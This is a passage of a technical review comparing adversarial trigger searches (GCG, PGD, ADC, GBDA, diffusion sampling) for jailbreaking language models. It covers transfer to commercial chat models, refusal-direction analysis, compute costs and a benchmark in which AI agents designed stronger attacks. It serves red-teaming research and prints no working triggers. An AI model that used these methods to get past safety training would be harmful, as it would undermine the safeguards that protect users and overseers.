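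But other things also improve transfer. If the variances are equal, using two source models raises the share that carries over from a half to two thirds, and using four raises it to four fifths, whether or not the text is fluent. Searching over many inputs similarly averages out each input's quirks. Models trained on similar data have more in common for a trigger to exploit. An attacker who tries many triggers on the target is also more likely to find one that works, even if no single trigger transfers well.

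### Triggers made on one classifier and tested on another

Greedy search produced some of the strongest recorded transfer between models. Wallace and colleagues used the averaged gradients of two models to make single-word triggers for the sentence pairs in SNLI. They tested these words on a third model, which had the same architecture as the second but used ELMo, which gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five trigger words for each label.

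| Correct label | ESIM (source) | Decomposable attention (source) | Decomposable attention with ELMo (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.69 | 88.96 | 90.25 |
| Neutral | 80.85 | 63.66 | 64.07 |
| Contradiction | 8.02 | 18.17 | 19.42 |

The unseen model did at least as badly as the source model with the same architecture on every label. Shared training data is probably the main explanation, since all three models had learned from the same sentence pairs, in which words such as "nobody" are closely tied to one label. The result also shows that transfer does not require joint generation, because a one-word trigger has nothing to generate jointly. It is still consistent with the idea that ordinary words transfer well.

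Longer, ungrammatical triggers are a better test of that idea. For reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues generated triggers on a model called BiDAF and tested them on three others with different architectures or word representations. They then repeated the search on two copies of BiDAF that differed only in the random seed used for training. The table shows the share of questions for which the model returned the attacker's chosen answer, and it averages the results for the three unseen models.

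| Question type | BiDAF, one source | Unseen models, one source | BiDAF, two sources | Unseen models, two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48.3% | 13.8% | 34.4% | 23.2% |
| When | 44.0% | 23.4% | 39.4% | 22.8% |
| Where | 46.7% | 8.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |

When the search used one source model, much of the triggers' effect was specific to BiDAF. Adding a second copy weakened the triggers on BiDAF and made two of the three clearly stronger on other models, as the invented model predicts. The new triggers were no more grammatical than the old ones, so fluency can't explain the gain. For "why" questions, both searches found the same trigger, which worked better on the unseen ELMo model (49.7%) than on BiDAF (31.6%).

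These triggers seem to exploit a tendency that reading comprehension models share. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "who", the triggers succeeded on BiDAF 96% to 100% of the time. The model apparently selects text that fits the type of question and relies less on the rest of the question, so a string of words can work as a trigger without being a sentence.

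Some tokens helped only on the source model, BiDAF. Deleting any token from a trigger weakened it on BiDAF, but a shortened version of the "why" trigger succeeded on the ELMo model 72.9% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the full trigger. Wallace and colleagues chose which tokens to delete by testing on the ELMo model, so part of that gain comes from fitting the trigger to that model.

They also made a nonsensical trigger that caused the smallest version of GPT-2 to write explicitly racist text in 63% of samples. The same trigger worked in 58% of samples on a version about three times as large. A nonsensical trigger can therefore work almost as well on a closely related model.

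### NUTS and GBDA

Song and colleagues tested whether triggers from NUTS, their latent search, transfer between film-review classifiers. One pair was trained on the same SST reviews but had different architectures, an LSTM (a small recurrent network) and BERT. The other pair were both LSTMs, one trained on SST and the other on the longer IMDB reviews. The table shows how many percentage points the target classifier's accuracy dropped.

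| Trigger made on | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT | LSTM | 41.26 | 25.33 |
| SST | IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| IMDB | SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

Every transfer lowered accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. With triggers made on the LSTM, BERT still classified about 79% of positive reviews correctly, but only 40% of negative ones. When triggers made on BERT were tested on the LSTM, the ones for positive reviews transferred better. Song and colleagues don't explain this reversal, and with so few triggers it could be due to chance in which phrases the search found.

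The transfers between datasets are the more interesting half of the table because the two models were trained on different reviews. Something in the phrases must have affected both models similarly. However, both datasets consist of English film reviews, so the models could easily have learned similar associations.

Song and colleagues report no greedy baseline in this test, so it can't show that joint triggers transfer better than greedy ones. It also lacks a control with random phrases. An unrelated phrase at the start of a review may confuse any classifier somewhat, and in the earlier LSTM tests, the best of 256 unoptimised phrases could halve the model's accuracy. Without knowing how much a typical random phrase lowers BERT's accuracy, we can't tell how much of the 13.91 or 51.19 points is due to the search.

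GBDA, the relaxation method of Guo and colleagues, produced much larger drops. They optimised its tables of token probabilities on a GPT-2 classifier, then tested texts drawn from them on BERT. BERT's accuracy fell from at least 93% on each dataset to 8.8% on AG News, 2.6% on Yelp and 8.5% on IMDB. Texts drawn from the same tables reduced ALBERT's accuracy on AG News to 7.5% and RoBERTa's to 10.7%.

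These are rewrites of individual texts, not universal triggers, and Guo and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 versions of each text until one fooled the target. On AG News, their attack, GBDA, needed an average of 107 queries per text, so the low final accuracy is weak evidence of how well a single sample transfers. BERT-Attack, which builds its changes directly on BERT, left accuracy slightly higher than GBDA did, after an average of 213 queries. GBDA needed only the target's label after each attempt, while BERT-Attack also used the target's scores.

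In one test, Guo and colleagues varied the weight of the term that keeps a rewrite close in meaning to the original. A lower weight allowed more aggressive changes, which transferred better to other models. The term constrains meaning, not fluency, but the result suggests that constraints meant to make attacks less noticeable can reduce transfer.

### Chat models in 2023 and 2024

The belief that gibberish triggers transfer widely comes largely from a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues. They used GCG to make triggers on two sizes of Vicuna and, in one case, also on two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the triggers on commercial models with 388 new harmful requests. The table shows the success rates, which are of historical interest because these models are long out of date.

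| Trigger | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Made on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several triggers | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

Success depended most on the target model. The same attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but 2.1% of those to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. This explanation fits the low figures for Claude but not the 31.7% for PaLM 2, although they gave PaLM 2 eight chances to comply with each request.

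Adding Guanaco as a source helped greatly on Claude 1 and slightly hurt on GPT-4. The Vicuna row reports the better of two triggers, while the next row reports only one, so the comparison may understate the benefit of extra sources. Zou and colleagues also found that transfer improved during the first half of a search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models kept falling slowly. They took this as a sign of overfitting, and the same explanation would follow from the invented model.

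The last row of the table combines the effects of trigger length and multiple attempts. It counts a request as a success if any available trigger worked, including a longer one built from the others. On GPT-3.5, the long trigger alone succeeded 79.6% of the time, so most of the improvement may come from length. On GPT-4, it succeeded 24.2% of the time, less than the short triggers at 34.5% and 29.1%, and the gain came from having several attempts. If the three triggers' successes on GPT-4 were independent, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual figure of 46.9% suggests that they tended to succeed on the same requests.

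Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) challenged the claim a year later in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the GCG searches with the same combinations of source models and tested the triggers on 13 open chat models. They measured the rise in harmful replies when they added each trigger, counting any fall as zero. On the larger Gemma model, the smaller Llama 2 chat model and one version of Starling, the average rise over three triggers was zero, so none of them increased harmful replies. Triggers did transfer to some other models, such as MPT and Guanaco.

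Meade and colleagues reproduced Zou and colleagues' transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they say the two sets of results don't conflict. The results differ partly because Zou and colleagues reported the best trigger, or the share of requests for which any trigger worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over triggers. The choice of target models also mattered. Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling had all gone through preference training, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse answers, while the models that were easier to attack had mostly learned to refuse by imitating examples.

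Two of Meade and colleagues' comparisons show that similar training data isn't enough for transfer. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on a few hundred safety examples mixed with ordinary instructions. Triggers from other models transferred to this model but almost never to the official chat version, which has the same base. They also made a copy of the official chat version by fine-tuning the base on its replies. The copy gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests without a trigger, but it was less robust than the official version, and GCG found effective triggers for it within the first few steps.

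Meade and colleagues' searches on the preference-trained models are harder to interpret. Triggers made on the larger Llama 2 chat model raised harmful replies on that same model by only 4 points on average, so they had little effect to carry over to other models. This is a failure of the search more than of transfer. The triggers made on Vicuna don't have that problem. The study tested only GCG, so its results don't show whether natural triggers would have done better on the same targets.

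### What a transferable trigger does inside the model

Ball and colleagues looked for features that predict which GCG triggers transfer. They made 100 triggers for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models from 2023 and 2024, then tried every trigger on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 pairs of trigger and request per model.

Their analysis uses the "refusal direction" found in earlier work. It is the average of the model's internal activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

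$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Activations that point further along $v$ go with refusal. If a request produces the activations $a$ on its own and $a'$ with the trigger added, the trigger's push is

$$\text{push} = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v.$$

A large push means the request looks much less like one to refuse. Ball and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict success from this push, the strength of the refusal signal before the trigger, and the size of any change at right angles to $v$. A push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation.

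Triggers made on Llama 3.2, the harder target, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen triggers did to Llama. The same feature predicted success for the Llama triggers, as those that produced a larger push on Qwen worked there more often. In the opposite direction, so few triggers worked that the regression showed no significant effect.

The large numbers explain less than they seem to, because Ball and colleagues measured the push in the target model while the trigger was acting on it. A large push is therefore close to a description of success. It is still unclear why a string made on one model should weaken the refusal signal in another. Ball and colleagues also tried rewarding a larger push during the search. On Llama 3.2, the average success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six reward strengths and fell below 1.4% at the two highest. This is some evidence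 that a larger push causes more success, but the gain is small and comes from picking the best setting.

The experiments included no fluent triggers. Testing several models with natural phrases and strings of fragments that have the same push would show whether naturalness itself affects transfer. If both kinds transferred equally well, naturalness would matter only through its effect on the push.

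### Prompts that never saw the target

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* makes the strongest recent claim for jointly generated text. Its prompts, sampled from a diffusion model, have low perplexity and transfer to many models, including commercial ones. Lüdke and colleagues report that their method improves most on earlier attacks when the target is a commercial model or one hardened against attack. They attribute the transfer to training data that the models share. The search doesn't fit the prompts to any one target, so the same samples can be used against all of them.

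The sampled prompts succeeded on at least 88% of requests to each of the three hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, an open model. GCG succeeded on only 20%, 8% and 1%, even though it searched on each target directly.

The number of attempts can explain part of this, since Lüdke and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts per request. Best-of-N, an attack in their comparison that just tries many random variations of a request, also reached 100% on the three ordinary chat models, so success on those models doesn't show that the diffusion model writes better prompts. On the hardened models, Best-of-N reached 6%, 77% and 2%, so the diffusion model must add something beyond many attempts.

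Fluency need not be the explanation, because the diffusion model can also change what the request asks for. Lüdke and colleagues also mention an earlier method that trained a language model to work backwards from a response to a prompt. Its prompts were more fluent and more transferable than those of gradient-based attacks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the method also differs from those attacks in how it searches and what it learned from, so the fluency may be a by-product of these differences.

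### An experiment to separate the explanations

A fair test would vary only the search and keep the source models, inputs, trigger length and number of attempts the same. A greedy search and a relaxation method, each run with and without a fluency term, would be enough to start with. If natural wording improves transfer, both searches should do better on unseen models with the fluency term than without it, and if updating the tokens together improves transfer, both relaxation versions should do better than their greedy counterparts. Latent search could be added later, but it can't run without its generator, so it can't by itself separate the effect of natural wording from that of joint updates.

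The researchers would have to choose the final triggers using only the source models and use the same list of permitted words throughout. Random phrases and random strings of the same length as the triggers would show how much damage any added text does. Only some of the target models should share training data with the sources. For chat models, the targets should also include models with each of the two kinds of safety training that Meade and colleagues compared. Since a stronger trigger has more effect to carry over, the results should include success rates on both the source and target models.

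The test would need many triggers per method, because testing each trigger on more inputs doesn't make up for having few triggers. If success rates on a new model vary between triggers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two methods' average success rates has a standard error of about 16 points with three triggers per method and about 5 points with thirty.

Repeating the test with more source models would check the proposed mechanism, because an advantage that comes from avoiding one model's quirks should shrink as the number of source models grows. Suppose the model-specific and shared parts of the effect have equal variance among gibberish triggers, and the model-specific part has half that variance among fluent ones. With one source model, fluent triggers would keep 67% of their effect and gibberish 50%. With four, they would keep 89% and 80%.

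## Which search succeeds most often for the same computing cost

GCG has at least five published success rates on Llama 2 7B. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues measured 69%, Zou and colleagues 56%, Hu and colleagues, who developed ADC, 54%, and Li, Wang and Mao 39%. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports 32%. In all five, GCG made a new trigger for each request. This 37-point spread is wider than many of the gaps between rival methods, so rates from different papers are weak evidence of which search is stronger.

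### Why published rates disagree

Part of the spread in success rates comes from how success was tested. Hu and colleagues compared GCG with ADC, which optimises mixtures of tokens and gradually narrows them to single ones. They used two tests: a classifier judged whether the reply did what the request asked, or the reply had to match a chosen text exactly. The last column gives results for a version that starts with ADC and finishes with GCG.

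| Model | Test | GCG | ADC | ADC, then GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Classifier | 53.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Exact match | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | Classifier | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Exact match | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | Classifier | 98.1% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | Exact match | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

On Llama 2, ADC leads GCG by 42 points when a classifier judges the reply, but trails by 9 when the reply must match a target exactly. ADC runs several searches side by side and checks a real text from each at every step, which gives it many chances to find one of the many replies that would satisfy a classifier. An exact match requires a very low loss, which ADC is slow to reach. This probably also explains why finishing with GCG helps so much on the exact-match test.

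Success rates also depend on tuning. GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax method, succeeded on 4% of single requests to Vicuna in Zou and colleagues' tests and on 40% in tests by Geisler and colleagues, who tried 256 combinations of settings for it. The two groups may have used different versions of Vicuna, but the tenfold difference suggests that Zou and colleagues' settings suited the method poorly. Trigger length can also favour one method, since a longer trigger gives a search more tokens to work with.

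The computing budget is the hardest thing to equalise, because researchers count it in steps, seconds or operations. A common estimate for a model with $N$ parameters reading $n$ tokens is $2Nn$ operations for a forward pass and $4Nn$ for a backward pass. A GCG step that measures $B$ candidates therefore costs

$$2Nn(B+1) + 4Nn = 2Nn(B+3).$$

A relaxation step that also measures the loss of one real text takes $2Nn + 4Nn + 2Nn = 8Nn$ operations. With 100 candidates, one GCG step takes as much computation as about 26 relaxation steps, so giving both methods the same number of steps strongly favours GCG. Hu and colleagues instead count a backward pass as equal to a forward pass, because the search needs gradients only for the input and not for the model's weights, which gives a ratio of 34.

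Running time depends on the hardware and on when a search stops. In the exact-match test on Llama 2, ADC's maximum number of operations was 93% of GCG's, but ADC took longer on average (21.5 minutes compared with 18.8). Searches stop as soon as they succeed, and ADC succeeded less often.

### How the lead changed between 2023 and 2025

In the first large comparison on chat models, Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna 7B produce each of 100 chosen texts exactly. GCG succeeded on 88% of them and AutoPrompt on 25%, while the two relaxation methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded on none. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 57%, AutoPrompt on 3%, and the relaxation methods again on none.

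All four methods used the same trigger length and number of steps. GCG and AutoPrompt also evaluated the same number of candidates, so the comparison between those two is fair. PEZ and GBDA ran 16 searches in parallel, but GCG still used about 16 times as many passes through the model. The result does not show whether relaxation was a poor idea or had received too little computation and tuning.

A year later, Geisler and colleagues improved the relaxation approach with their version of PGD. After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna 7B, PGD had succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%.

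With 100 requests, PGD's lead over GCG could easily be chance. PGD worked on 25 requests in parallel, and its 60 seconds is the total time divided by 25, so the whole group took 25 minutes. This is a reasonable way to measure computing time for someone with many requests, but a single request would not finish in a minute. In 60 seconds, GCG completed about 18 steps and PGD about 1,700. Both come to roughly 5,000 passes through the model, so the comparison seems fairer than the step counts suggest.

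Geisler and colleagues tried 128 combinations of settings for PGD but describe no tuning for GCG. They tuned on 50 of the benchmark's 100 requests, so PGD and GBDA may do worse on new requests than the results suggest. They measured success with a crude test that looks for stock refusal phrases.

Some of the same researchers compared the two methods again in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, using 200 requests and a classifier as judge, and also tried a different objective. The usual loss rewards a trigger for making one fixed opening likely. A search can reduce this loss without succeeding more often, because a model can begin as the attacker wants and then give a harmless answer. In one example, the wanted opening had a probability above 60%, but the rest of the reply was harmless.

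The new objective is the average score $R$ that a judge gives to the model's own replies. To estimate its gradient, the method draws $K$ replies $y_1,\dots,y_K$ and computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j)\right)\nabla \log p(y_i \mid x,t).$$

Each reply's weight is its score minus the average score of the others. If three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30, so the search makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely.

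| Model | GCG, fixed opening | PGD, fixed opening | GCG, judged replies | PGD, judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 56% | 88% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 54% | 87% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 17% | 56% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% | 73% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 87% | 95% | 94% |

With a fixed opening, neither method is consistently better. PGD leads GCG by 22 points on Llama 3 but trails it by 15 on Llama 2. PGD had the advantage of triggers two and a half times as long, while GCG had the advantage of about 17 times as many passes.

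Changing the objective doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 and put it ahead of PGD. Some of that lead may be artificial, because GCG's search used the same judge that graded the final replies, while PGD's used a different one. But in a further test on Llama 3, the objective mattered more than how the search found its candidates. Choosing among randomly proposed replacements by the new objective worked much better than ordinary GCG, which uses the gradient to propose them.

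PGD succeeded much less often than GCG in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*. On Qwen 2.5 7B, PGD succeeded on 68% of requests and GCG on 96%. On Llama 3 8B, PGD succeeded on 13% and GCG on 70%, whereas in the earlier comparison PGD had succeeded on 57% and GCG on 35%. PGD ran for at most a fifth as many steps as in the earlier comparison, with much shorter triggers. GCG's settings were similar in both comparisons, but its success rate on Llama 3 8B doubled, perhaps because an attack now counted as successful if any of the replies it produced was harmful.

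In this test, the step limits allowed GCG more than 80 times as many passes as PGD. Lüdke and colleagues plotted success against operations and judged the two about equally efficient. GCG's higher final success rate may therefore be due more to its longer search than to a better search method.

Diffusion sampling beat both, with a 100% success rate on Qwen and Llama 3, but it had the easier task of rewriting the whole request. Lüdke and colleagues found that it used orders of magnitude less compute than the other attacks, but they counted only the compute used to generate the prompts. The target model also has to answer up to 2,000 prompts per request, and a judge has to assess the answers. By the same count, an attack that makes random changes to the request uses almost no compute, although it needs just as many answers.

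### A benchmark with meaningless targets

*Claudini* (2026), which used AI agents to design new search methods, provides the most even comparison so far. As a baseline, it implemented 33 published methods and ran them all with the same number of operations and the same trigger length.

The search had to find a 15-token trigger that made the model produce a target of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The task included no request for the model to refuse. A random sequence has no meaning for a search to exploit, so the result depends on how well the method lowers the loss. A solution should exist, because 15 tokens leave room for the target and an instruction to repeat it.

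The budget was $10^{17}$ operations per target. By the formula above, that allows a model with 7 billion parameters about 286,000 forward passes over the 25 tokens of trigger and target, close to the budget of a typical GCG run.

The losses appear to be averages per token. A model that gave 150,000 tokens equal probability would have an average loss of about 12, and the weakest methods have losses around that level or higher. A loss of 2.45 corresponds to a probability of about 9% for each correct token, and a loss of 0.26 to about 77%.

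The next table gives the average loss of some unmodified methods on new targets, across five open models from 2023 and 2024.

| Method | Family | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with reweighted gradients | Greedy | 3.23 |
| GCG with momentum | Greedy | 3.85 |
| GCG with combined changes | Greedy | 3.88 |
| GCG with a draft model | Greedy | 4.10 |
| GCG | Greedy | 4.43 |
| PGD | Relaxation | 4.44 |
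| ADC | Relaxation | 4.47 |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | Greedy | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt | Greedy | 9.24 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Relaxation | 11.21 |
| Regularised relaxation | Relaxation | 16.48 |
| COLD-Attack | Relaxation | 17.77 |

Greedy methods hold the top eight places, with PGD and ADC just behind. The difference between GCG, PGD and ADC is too small to matter, since results for a single method typically varied by one to three points from target to target. The best greedy variants have a clearer lead over PGD and ADC. GBDA and PEZ did badly even when every method used the same number of operations, so GCG's larger budget was probably not the main reason they failed in 2023.

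COLD-Attack's last place is weak evidence about how well it serves its usual purpose, because the researchers removed every component designed for fluency or for dealing with refusals, and fluency is much of what COLD-Attack is for. They also point out that a low rank here doesn't mean a method is weak at its original task. The benchmark excludes latent search and diffusion samplers, which makes sense because both are built to produce natural text. For latent search, the closest comparison is still the one on classifiers, where greedy search usually beat NUTS.

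Improvements reported in one paper didn't always carry over. *Faster-GCG* (2024) describes a greedy method that reached about the same loss as GCG with an eighth of the candidates per step. On random targets, its average loss was about 10.8, far worse than GCG's 4.43. The same paper found that screening candidates with a draft model led to higher losses than ordinary GCG, whereas in *Claudini* it led to slightly lower ones. The random targets may suit some methods better than others, and a new implementation can miss details that made the original work.

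### What the AI agents built from these methods

The researchers then gave agents the code and results of all 33 methods and asked for a better method. Each agent proposed a search method, programmed it, tested it on five random targets and used the result to plan the next attempt. The best-known run used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, for 100 experiments. For comparison, the researchers had an automatic tuning program try 100 combinations of settings for each of the 25 strongest published methods.

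On new targets for Qwen 2.5 7B, Claude's best design reached a loss of 0.26. The best tuned method in the main comparison, a greedy one, reached 2.45, and another tuned greedy method in the appendix did slightly better, at 2.24.

Claude's design combines ADC with a technique from a greedy method. The technique changes how much different parts of the model contribute to the gradient. A separate agent using Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same combination and scored 0.24. This makes a lucky accident less likely, although both agents started from the same library of methods.

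Updating all the tokens together does not explain the result by itself, because PGD does that too. When Claude added the same gradient technique to PGD, the loss on the development targets was 8.66, though Claude tried this only once and better settings might have helped. The ADC version beat the best tuned published method, which had a loss of 1.41 on those targets, within the first six experiments, and later tuning lowered its loss to 0.54. Three other changes to ADC gave losses between 10.7 and 12.1, little better than guessing.

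The final drop in loss on the development targets, from 0.54 to 0.12, came from changing how the method adds up the losses of its parallel searches, followed by 46 rounds of tuning. The researchers note that this change has the same effect as rescaling the step size. Without the gradient technique, the same change had given a loss of 9.11. The method's performance therefore depends on a particular combination of parts and extensive tuning. Tuning alone wasn't enough, since the automatic program reduced ADC's loss on Qwen only from 8.62 to 5.24.

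Claude did much worse when it began with GCG alone. Its best loss on the development targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. This is consistent with mixtures of tokens having helped, but the library also contained many improvements to greedy search, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mixtures.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, instead exploited the fact that the trigger was longer than the target and put the target itself into the starting text. The loss fell to 0.04, the lowest of all, but the researchers excluded this version because it improved the starting point, not the search.

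The advantage of Claude's design also varies from model to model.

| Search | Average | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ADC-based design | 1.85 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 1.41 | 2.33 |
| Best tuned greedy method on average | 2.51 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.24 | 1.86 | 3.27 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 5.32 | 1.68 | 3.55 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 7.62 | 1.78 | 5.04 |
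| PGD | 4.44 | 3.54 | 3.64 | 7.12 | 1.88 | 6.04 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.63 | 2.57 | 8.62 | 0.27 | 4.25 |
| ADC, tuned | 6.03 | 10.89 | 5.74 | 5.24 | 1.27 | 7.02 |

Averaged over the five models, the lead of Claude's design over the best tuned greedy method shrinks, with a loss of 1.85 against 2.51. On Llama 2, tuned GCG has the lowest loss, and even ordinary GCG beats Claude's design, although Claude had used Llama 2 during development. On Gemma 2 2B, unmodified ADC does best. The strongest evidence for Claude's design comes from Llama 3 8B, where the lead is still large even though the model was not used in development.

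Tuning changed the results more than the choice among GCG, PGD and ADC did. It lowered GCG's average loss by more than a point, while the three methods' average losses were within 0.04 of one another before tuning. But the program tuned every method on Qwen alone, and this lowered ADC's loss on Qwen while raising it on the other four models. Claude's run used three models in turn, which may be one reason its design held up better on other models. In the paper's other setting, the best designs were derived from greedy search.
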